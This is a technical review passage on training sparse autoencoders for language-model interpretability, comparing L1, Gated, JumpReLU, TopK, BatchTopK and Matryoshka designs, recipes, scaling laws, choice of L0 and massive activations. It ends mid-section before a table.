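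Classifiers using feature activations at the end of the prompt could predict errors. Given one question that the model got wrong and one that it got right, they identified the one it got wrong 71.5 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent by chance. But a feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to a difficult topic or to the letter A. The team therefore presented the questions in three formats and several answer orders, and discarded features that depended heavily on letter, format, order or subject matter. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this filter and several others. The team shortlisted 300 of these and selected 55 for intervention, mostly because their decoder directions pointed consistently towards either the correct letter or the strongest wrong one.

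They then changed one feature at a time on up to ten questions where it was especially active. They set it to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions. The table covers changes made on the tokens of the questions and answer options.

| | Selected features | Random active features |
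|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 35 | 8 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features influenced the answers more than the random ones did. They corrected 0.189 per cent of the initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for the random features. But they also turned about as many right answers wrong as they corrected. The changes in margin averaged almost exactly zero, and their direction was not stable when the same question appeared in another format or order. On the last token of the prompt, the random features moved the margin more than the selected ones, by an average of 0.237 compared with 0.154.

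Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses SAE features to detect false statements by language models. The HalluSAE features moved the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, more than eleven times as much as the selected features. Yet 95.5 per cent of the HalluSAE features failed the filter for letters, formats and similar artefacts, and they did not correct a detectably larger share of errors. A feature can therefore predict mistakes and strongly influence the output without causing the mistakes. The team tested only single features in two small models, so the errors may still depend on many features acting together.

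## The revised L1 recipe and its use on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

Anthropic trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet with a revised version of its 2023 recipe. It published the revision in April 2024, a month before the Sonnet results. This is the most developed form of L1 training the company has described, because its January 2025 recipe replaced the L1 penalty. The team asked readers to treat the April update like informal remarks at a lab meeting, and had not tested every change separately.

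### A penalty that ignores column length

The 2023 recipe held every decoder column at length one, so that rescaling alone could not lower the penalty. The April loss instead multiplies each activation by the length of its column:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

averaged over activation vectors, where $d_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$. A feature with an activation of 4 and a column of length one has a penalty of $4\lambda$, and the penalty is still $4\lambda$ if training halves the activation and doubles the column.

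The penalty now depends only on the length of the vector a feature adds, so the columns can have any length. Training no longer needs the gradient correction or the rescaling after each step, both of which require careful synchronisation with Adam (Brzozowski and Chung, *Aligned Training*, 2026). The older constraint on column length is still common, according to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026).

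The Anthropic team believed that this was its most important change. But the new loss doesn't change which SAE is best. For every SAE with columns of different lengths, another SAE with columns of length one produces the same reconstructions and has the same penalty. Any gain must therefore come from gradient descent finding a better solution when the lengths are free to change.

After training, the team converts the SAE to that equivalent form. If $e_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its encoder bias, the new values are

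$$e_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, e_i, \qquad b_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

The decoder bias stays the same. The rescaling works because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A feature with an activation of 6 and a column of length 0.5 becomes one with an activation of 3 and a column of length 1. Without rescaling, researchers could still rank one feature's examples by activation, but they could not compare activations between features.

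### The defaults

Here $n$ is again the number of values in an activation vector and $m$ the number of features.

| Setting | Default | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | Multiplied by one constant, so that their average length is √n | Gives λ a similar meaning in models of different sizes |
| Decoder at the start | Columns in random directions, usually of length 0.1 | Gives each feature a different direction to begin from |
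| Encoder at the start | Transpose of the decoder | Makes each feature detect the direction that it adds |
| λ | Rises from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of steps | Gives features time to find useful directions |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to zero over the last 20% of steps | Lets the weights settle |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | Stays below the size at which larger batches bring little benefit |
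| Gradient | Scaled down to length 1 if it is longer | Limits the damage from an unusually large gradient |
| Dead features | No resampling | Fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end |

The team explained its reasons for the scaling, the batch size and the lack of resampling. The purposes given for the other settings are the usual ones, or follow from the team's earlier findings. For example, raising λ slowly is an obvious way to keep the L1 penalty from killing features early, which Anthropic described as a constant struggle in its February 2024 update. In a run of the default 200,000 steps, the penalty reaches full strength at step 10,000.

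With batches of 4,096, such a run uses about 819 million activation vectors, a tenth as many as the 2023 run. The encoder also no longer subtracts the decoder bias from its input. Anthropic had identified this subtraction in February as the source of the direction shared by extremely rare features.

Gao and colleagues also start the encoder as the decoder's transpose, and count this among their two main defences against dead features. Unlike tied weights, the two matrices can then move apart during training. But the starting point gets worse as the SAE gets wider. With columns of length $c$ in random directions and all biases at zero, about half the features are active on any vector, and together they produce a reconstruction of roughly

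$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m c^2}{2n}\, x.$$

For vectors of 512 numbers and columns of length 0.1, an SAE with 131,072 features starts with reconstructions about 1.3 times as long as the input, and one with a million features starts with reconstructions about ten times as long. The Anthropic team had noticed that the initial error grew with the number of features, and thought that better initialisation might make gradient clipping unnecessary. Its 2025 recipe multiplies the initial encoder weights by $n/m$, which cancels the growth.

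The April recipe drops ghost grads as well as resampling. Ghost grads are extra gradients that push dead features towards reducing the remaining reconstruction error. Anthropic's experience with them shows that one part of a recipe is hard to judge in isolation. In February it found that a bug had applied ghost grads to every feature at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the loss worse. By March it had reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped noticeably, because other changes and bug fixes had superseded them.

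The team adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 per cent, or if it simplified the recipe at roughly equal loss. The team reports that the 2023 recipe often produced many dead or nearly identical features in wide SAEs, while the new one scaled to several million features without trouble. It gives no table comparing the two recipes, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

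### Choosing λ

The April update does give results for three values of λ on several small models. These are for the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 features and 200,000 steps in each run:

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Comparing training losses doesn't show which row is best, because λ is part of the loss. The same SAE has a higher loss at λ = 10 than at λ = 2. Anthropic says it ultimately picks the λ that produces the features most useful for later analysis.

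The best choice of λ depends on the analysis. Someone who wants to read every active feature on a 20-token prompt would have about 170 activations to read with λ = 10, and about 1,630 with λ = 2. But the SAE with λ = 10 loses 16 per cent of what the residual stream contributes to the model's predictions, and this may include the part under study, so someone tracing how the model arrives at an answer might accept a longer list. Going from λ = 10 to λ = 5 adds about 25 active features per token and recovers another 6.6 percentage points of the loss. Going from 5 to 2 adds 48 and recovers 5.3 points, so each extra feature recovers less than half as much. This makes 5 a reasonable default, though the table alone can't show that its features are easier to interpret.

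A practitioner could train one SAE at each value, discard those that lose too much of the model's performance, and rate a random sample of features from each remaining SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. Besides adding to the reading, a low λ may produce features that are polysemantic when weakly active. Anthropic remarked that features tend to behave this way in SAEs like those of another group, which had 60 to 100 active features for vectors of 128 numbers.

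Small differences in L0 are not very informative. In one comparison, training half as many features for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30 per cent. Many of the active features must have been activating so weakly that they hardly affected either term.

Scaling the vectors doesn't make λ fully portable either. With λ = 5, L0 was 33 on this residual stream, 39 on the MLP of a one-layer model and 70 on an MLP in the four-layer model.

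### Scaling laws

Once λ is fixed, researchers can use the loss to choose the width and training time. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps, so training a million features for 200,000 steps takes as much compute as training two million for 100,000. To find the best split, Anthropic trained SAEs of many widths for different numbers of steps on the four-layer model. For each compute budget, it recorded the lowest loss and the width and number of steps that achieved it.

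Templeton and colleagues used the same method for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team then searched for the best learning rate at several compute budgets, found that it fell as the budget grew, and extrapolated this trend to its largest runs.

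Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled". Minimising loss for a given budget makes sense for a language model, because its predictions are what people use. SAEs are trained for their features, and a wide SAE can reach a low error more easily without having learned good ones. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so doubling the width required about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. They recommend a training length between the two approaches. Their objection applies to any SAE, but the exponent may differ for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which they did not use.

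A more recent scaling law concerns storage. The 2023 recipe never reused a vector. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total number of training vectors fixed and varied how many were different. If an SAE trains on $N$ vectors in total, of which $U$ are different, each one recurs $R = N/U - 1$ times after its first use. They estimate the equivalent number of fresh vectors as

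$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where $R^*$ is a fitted constant that measures how many repeats remain useful. Suppose $R^*$ is 10, and an SAE goes through 40 million vectors 16 times, for a total of 640 million. Then $R$ is 15, and the training is worth about 350 million fresh vectors. In their fit, $R^*$ falls by about 30 per cent when the width doubles, so wide SAEs benefit less from repetition.

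In training runs on 1.28 billion vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, counting repeats, an SAE with about 16,000 features needed only 20 million different vectors to come within half a percentage point of its best explained variance. An SAE with about 128,000 features needed 160 million. The experiments used three types of SAE, none with an L1 penalty, so the result is worth checking on an L1 SAE before relying on it. If it holds, a run of the April recipe with 131,072 features could store perhaps a fifth to two fifths of its 819 million vectors and reuse them.

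### Three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues chose Sonnet's residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so an SAE takes less compute to train there. An SAE trained there may also be able to recover a feature that the model builds up over several layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

All three SAEs used λ = 5. The scaling laws determined the number of training steps for the largest one. A feature counted as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens.

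| Features | Dead | Features still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Each SAE had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. These bounds are loose, but they suggest that Sonnet was harder to reconstruct than the four-layer model, where the same λ gave 33 active features and an error of 16 per cent. Gao and colleagues saw a similar trend in the GPT-4 family, where larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

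The dead features are harder to explain. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1 per cent of its features died, using the same threshold of 10 million, and gave this as its reason for not resampling. The smallest Sonnet SAE comes close to that figure, but the others have much higher rates. The 34-million-feature SAE has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

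Some of these features may be rare rather than dead. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and found that an SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one token in 12 million. A feature that rare has about a 43 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 10 million tokens. For the middle SAE, the frequency is one in 2.7 million and the chance is only about 2.5 per cent, so rarity can't explain why 35 per cent of its features seemed dead.

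The new loss does not prevent dead features by itself. Brzozowski and Chung used it to train SAEs with only about 4,000 features on two small open models, and found that about 20 per cent of the features were dead. They trained on 50 million tokens, far fewer than the April recipe uses. They then required the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1, the value that Bricken and colleagues had observed in working features. This constraint reduced dead features to nearly zero and improved the reconstructions, without resampling or an additional loss term. They tested it only on models much smaller than Sonnet, with at most about 65,000 features, so it might not have prevented the dead features in the 34-million-feature run.

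Gao and colleagues kept dead features down to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million features. They combined the transposed start with an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. So a high death rate can be avoided at this size, although their SAE also differed in having no L1 penalty.

The largest Sonnet SAE would probably have been far too small even if all its features had been alive. By the frequency rule above, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in that one layer. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with the same method would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

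### Low loss and interpretable features

The recipe, from the penalty to the scaling laws, is designed to lower the training loss. Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", which is interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They had found that SAEs with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable features, a lower L0 and fewer dead features. But they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure, and did not know how to tell whether they had balanced reconstruction error and sparsity well. The April update warns that the connection between loss and useful features may not hold at sufficient scale.

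Better measurements had already come with worse features in February 2024, when Anthropic's team tried a penalty that acts like L1 on weak activations but levels off for strong ones, which avoids shrinkage. L0 and loss recovered both improved, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In June, after testing other designs that produce features this frequently active, the team suspected that it had been too pessimistic about the penalty, at least for wide and very sparse SAEs. It also pointed out that removing shrinkage can greatly reduce the error without changing the directions an SAE has learned.

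Wider SAEs might also lower the loss without finding new concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study properties that a model represents along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. When the researchers trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added up to several dozen features, because each feature could cover a shorter arc. In a simulation where the most common property behaved this way and the loss fell slowly enough, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct properties.

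It is unknown whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features, which Michaud and colleagues consider perhaps their most important observation. If real activations vary in the same way, such curves may take up few of an SAE's features.

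## Replacements for the L1 penalty, from 2024

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it causes shrinkage because it depends on how strong those features are. In 2024 several teams replaced the penalty or restricted what it acts on, using designs that determine whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength.

### Gates and thresholds

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues published in April 2024, computes two numbers for each feature from the same encoder row $w_i$:

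$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{mag}}.$$

A feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(m_i)$ if its gate value $\pi_i$ is positive, and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it does not directly shrink the activations that the decoder uses. Because the gate only turns features on or off, the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training it. The loss therefore has an extra term that makes the SAE also reconstruct $x$ from the gate values, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

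Because both numbers depend on $w_i \cdot x$, the gate opens exactly when $m_i$ exceeds $\theta_i = b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i} b_i^{\text{gate}}$. When $\theta_i$ is positive, a Gated SAE is therefore an ordinary SAE with a threshold for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such thresholds directly, using a function called JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

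Here $z$ is the pre-activation, the encoder's output before any nonlinearity. The method also replaces the L1 penalty with the number of active features, so each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its strength. If a feature of strength $a$ is present alone, keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $a^2$. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and any feature above it keeps its full strength.

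The threshold has the same problem as the count. On any one token, a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes which features are active, so the slope is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because raising the threshold a little removes the activations just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

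The term $I_i$ is the error the SAE adds by dropping the feature, $\lambda$ is the penalty it avoids, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If dropping the feature adds less error than $\lambda$, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

Hardly any pre-activations lie exactly at the threshold $\theta$, so training uses those within a window of width $\varepsilon$ around it. Within that window, it treats JumpReLU as having a slope of $-\theta/\varepsilon$ with respect to the threshold. This substitute gradient is called a straight-through estimator. Narrowing the window makes the estimate less biased but noisier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, for vectors scaled to an average squared length of 1. In their version, the sparsity penalty updates only the thresholds, and all the other weights are trained only to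 reconstruct.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE, based on a design from 2013, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Reconstruction error is then the main term in the loss, and the user sets L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that gives the desired value.

A feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient. To revive such features, Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss. On each token, they take the dead features with the highest pre-activations and use them to reconstruct the error that the living features leave:

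$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert (x - \hat{x}) - W_d\, z_{\text{dead}} \rVert^2.$$

This term has a small weight in the total loss. The dead features learn directions that the rest of the SAE is missing, until some of them activate strongly enough to enter the top $k$.

A small example shows how the designs differ. Suppose an SAE has four features whose directions are the four axes, so that its pre-activations are the entries of the activation vector. In one activation vector, (3, 1, 0.8, 0.3), the first three entries come from real features and the 0.3 is interference. In another, (2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), only the 2 comes from a real feature.

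| Method | Output for (3, 1, 0.8, 0.3) | Squared error | Output for (2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | (3, 1, 0.8, 0.3) | 0 | (2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 |
| ReLU with L1, λ = 1 | (2.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.84 | (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.39 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 0.73 | (2, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.05 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | (3, 1, 0.8, 0) | 0.09 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.14 |

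The L1 penalty finds the right features but reduces the strength of each by 0.5. TopK keeps the strengths, but it requires exactly two active features per token, so it drops a real feature from the first vector and lets interference through in the second. Gao and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and would prefer to constrain only the average number of active features per token.

For a batch of $B$ vectors, BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which vectors they come from. With the two vectors above as the batch and $k$ = 2, it keeps 3, 2, 1 and 0.8, the same result as JumpReLU. However, a token's features then depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, practitioners therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, which makes the model a JumpReLU SAE. In *Training SAEs*, Stevens sets this threshold to a running average of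 the smallest activation kept in each training batch.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Limiting the number of active features can itself distort them. For example, a token about Labradors is also about dogs, so separate features for the two concepts would both be active on it. But if the Labrador feature's direction includes the dog direction, that feature can represent both concepts while the dog feature stays inactive. This is called feature absorption, and L1, TopK and JumpReLU all encourage it. The dog feature then fails to activate on Labradors for no visible reason.

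A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several SAEs of increasing width inside one another. With widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$, its reconstruction loss is

$$L = \sum_j \big\lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m_j)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}^{(m_j)}$ uses only the first $m_j$ features. If the dog feature is among the first 4,096 and the Labrador feature is not, the narrowest reconstruction of a Labrador token needs the dog feature to be active. The early features tend to be general and frequent, and the later ones more specific.

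The nested losses take longer to compute, and the narrow levels tend to merge correlated concepts, as any SAE with too few features does. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, therefore advises caution with very narrow inner levels. By contrast, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which released Matryoshka SAEs for three Gemma models, used narrower levels than the original work, to make the most frequent features easier to study.

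### How the designs compare

Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2, a small language model, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 at the same L0, by a margin that grew with the number of features. Gated SAEs did about as well as TopK. To see how much of TopK's advantage over L1 came from avoiding shrinkage, they kept each SAE's active features fixed and refitted only their strengths. Refitting tended to raise the activations in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which confirms that TopK avoids shrinkage. It closed only part of the gap between them, so TopK must also choose better features or learn better directions.

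Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs, and as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. JumpReLU also avoids TopK's sorting step. Five people rated 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The team also trained Gated SAEs with the penalty from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and found that they no longer needed resampling, which gives that recipe some independent support.

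TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens, and these tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of all features, but they matter more than that share suggests because they are active so often. Sixty of them in an SAE of 131,000 features would add an average of at least six active features per token.

Anthropic repeated the comparison in June 2024 with L1 SAEs included. Gated and TopK SAEs both had much lower errors at the same L0, even though the team had spent less effort on tuning them. They also had very different feature densities:

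| SAE | L0 | Features active on over 1% of tokens | Features active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The team then scored 100 features from these designs without knowing which design each came from, and found no discernible difference in interpretability. With so few features per SAE, the test could have detected only a large difference. The raters also did not see the weakest activations, because their pattern would have revealed the design. In a TopK SAE with $k$ = 100, the team found dozens of features that were active on more than one token in ten and seemed mostly uninterpretable.

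In August 2024 Anthropic compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 260,000 features, on a medium-sized model. In its tests, a language model predicted where features were active. All the newer designs beat plain L1 and performed about equally well. This similarity is unsurprising, because the designs share their main improvement and differ mostly in how they find the threshold. Anthropic warned against reading much into the small differences, which its tests were probably too coarse to measure, and suggested choosing by other properties, such as ease of use and reliability at larger scales.

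### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 combines JumpReLU with a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big) + L_P.$$

For a column of length one, the penalty is $0.38\lambda_S$ for an activation of 0.1, $0.96\lambda_S$ for an activation of 0.5, and almost exactly $\lambda_S$ for any activation above 1. It is therefore effectively a count of strong activations. Its slope is still nonzero for activations near zero, so it can train the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds.

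The suggested default for $\lambda_S$ is 20, although the same update mentions values around 10. The April 2024 recipe used an L1 coefficient of 5 with the same scaling of the vectors. In the one-feature calculation, that L1 penalty sets activations below 2.5 to zero and reduces all others by 2.5. The tanh penalty at 20 has a cutoff of about 4.5 and leaves stronger activations almost unchanged. A feature of strength 6 comes out as 3.5 under the old recipe and as 6 under the new one.

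The last term, $L_P$, keeps inactive features trainable:

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 0.000003.$$

The pre-act loss applies on every token where a feature is inactive, which is nearly all of them, so its coefficient has to be tiny. In the published formula, $f_i$ is the activation after the threshold, which is zero for an inactive feature, so the loss can only lower the feature's threshold or shorten its decoder column. If the code uses the value before the threshold, as the name suggests, the loss also trains the encoder to respond more strongly. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful against dead features.

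The encoder biases also help prevent dead features. Before training, the team runs a sample of data through the encoder and sets each bias so that its feature is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the vectors, where $m$ is the number of features. In an SAE with a million features, each one starts out active on 1 per cent of tokens. If a feature's encoder row gives a value above 2.5 on 1 per cent of the sample, and the threshold is 1.1, the bias should be 1.1 − 2.5 = −1.4. About 10,000 features are then active on each token at the start. $\lambda_S$ rises steadily from zero over the whole run, so that number can fall gradually. The rule suits wide SAEs, because with 16,384 features each would start out active on 61 per cent of tokens, and with fewer than 10,000 the fraction would exceed 1.

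Anthropic trains $t$, the logarithm of the threshold, and starts it at 0.1, which makes the initial threshold about 1.1. SAELens' settings for the same recipe start the threshold itself at 0.1, so anyone copying the recipe should check which of the two their code stores. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because Anthropic did not test each choice separately.

### Present practice

The SAELens guide lists BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK as state of the art, and L1, Gated and TopK as legacy designs. It describes BatchTopK as easy to train, and JumpReLU as possibly better but trickier. According to the guide, Anthropic's tanh penalty for JumpReLU is somewhat easier to use than the original count penalty, and the count penalty works best with at least two billion training tokens.

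Two recent releases show what large teams choose. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at Alibaba for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. Both use JumpReLU, but with different settings from Anthropic's:

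| Setting | Anthropic, January 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | tanh | Squared distance from a target L0 | Count, with a target L0 |
| Target L0 | None | 10 to 150 | 80 or 160 |
| Penalty rises over | The whole run | 50,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Window width ε | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 20,480 |

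Anthropic's and Google's window widths differ less than they appear to, because Anthropic scales its vectors of $n$ numbers to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$ and Google scales its vectors to a length of about 1. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Anthropic's window is equivalent to about 0.03 on Google's scale, which is still about thirty times wider than Google's window.

Google's squared penalty grows as L0 moves above or below the target, so the user can choose L0 almost as directly as with TopK. McDougall and colleagues add a Matryoshka loss, which Google DeepMind (2025) credits with helping SAEs detect more useful concepts. They also penalise features that are active too often. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Such features were the main drawback of the original JumpReLU design. The researchers now expect more from using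 SAEs on real problems than from inventing new designs.

TopK is still used despite its legacy label. He et al. compare five open collections, and two of them, Llama Scope and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope (2026), use it.

None of the five replacements uses L1, but plain L1 still has a place in teaching and research. The first complete training script in SAELens' guide trains an L1 SAE, which the guide recommends as a starting point for understanding the method. He et al. still introduce SAEs with the L1 loss before switching to a count of active features. Researchers also train L1 SAEs as a baseline, and one such comparison, on massive activations, found that they had an advantage that the newer designs had lost.

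### Choosing L0

Most of these designs require the user to choose L0 or a target for it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong features. This differs from the view implied by plots of reconstruction error against L0, where the choice is a trade-off and a lower L0 only makes the reconstruction less accurate.

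An SAE that is allowed too few active features per token can lower its error by combining concepts in one feature. Suppose concept A is present at strength 1 on a set of tokens, concept B is also present at strength 1 on half of them, and the SAE may use only one feature on these tokens. If the feature contains only A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 when it is not, for an average of 0.5. If the feature contains A plus half of B, the error is 0.25 every time. The mixed feature halves the average error, but it no longer represents A alone.

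Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed every feature with others, yet its squared error was only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that they built from the true features and held to the same L0. Someone comparing the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore rank the correct SAE below the wrong one. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of the features it learned were still correct.

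The contamination depends on which features occur together. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The SAE's directions for four of the features gained a positive component of the fifth when it tended to occur with them, and a negative component when it tended to occur without them. In a language model, a feature for French poetry could gain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature in this way.

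To find the right L0 when the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at several values and compare their decoder columns. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

Mixed features share components, which raises this average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0, but the underlying features there were perpendicular, so any similarity between columns was a sign of mixing. A language model's own features probably overlap, which makes the average harder to interpret. In Gemma-2-2b, the L0 that the method picked still coincided with the best results on a separate test, which uses a few SAE features to classify text. The team concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

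This seems to conflict with Anthropic's June 2024 advice to aim for a low L0. Anthropic had found that higher values produced uninterpretable features that were active very often, but Google's frequency penalty removes such features without lowering L0. Other evidence favours moderate values. Gao and colleagues tested how well single features from GPT-2 could classify text, and by Anthropic's reading the best results came at an L0 of 64 to 128. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one set of its SAEs, recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

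If the right L0 is uncertain, it is safer to start too high. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, an SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. Anthropic's recipe also starts high, with about 10,000 active features per token.

### Massive activations

Many language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations make other tokens attend to the tokens that carry them. They can also dominate an SAE's training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found this in ten models, where a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers.

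A dominant first principal component (PC1) inflates explained variance. If PC1 holds 99 per cent of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but captures only 70 per cent of the remaining variance scores 99.7 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

The random seed also affects which features seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then looked for the top 50 in SAEs trained with other seeds. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

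This happens because an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0), with a strength of 10. One feature along it with an activation of 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 8.33, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second components cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves a large uncancelled component, so both seem vital to the model, although another run may use a different pair. TopK doesn't favour the single feature as long as both solutions fit within $k$. The L1 penalty does, because the activations sum to 10 for the single feature and 16.7 for the pair.

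The experiments bear this out. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run:

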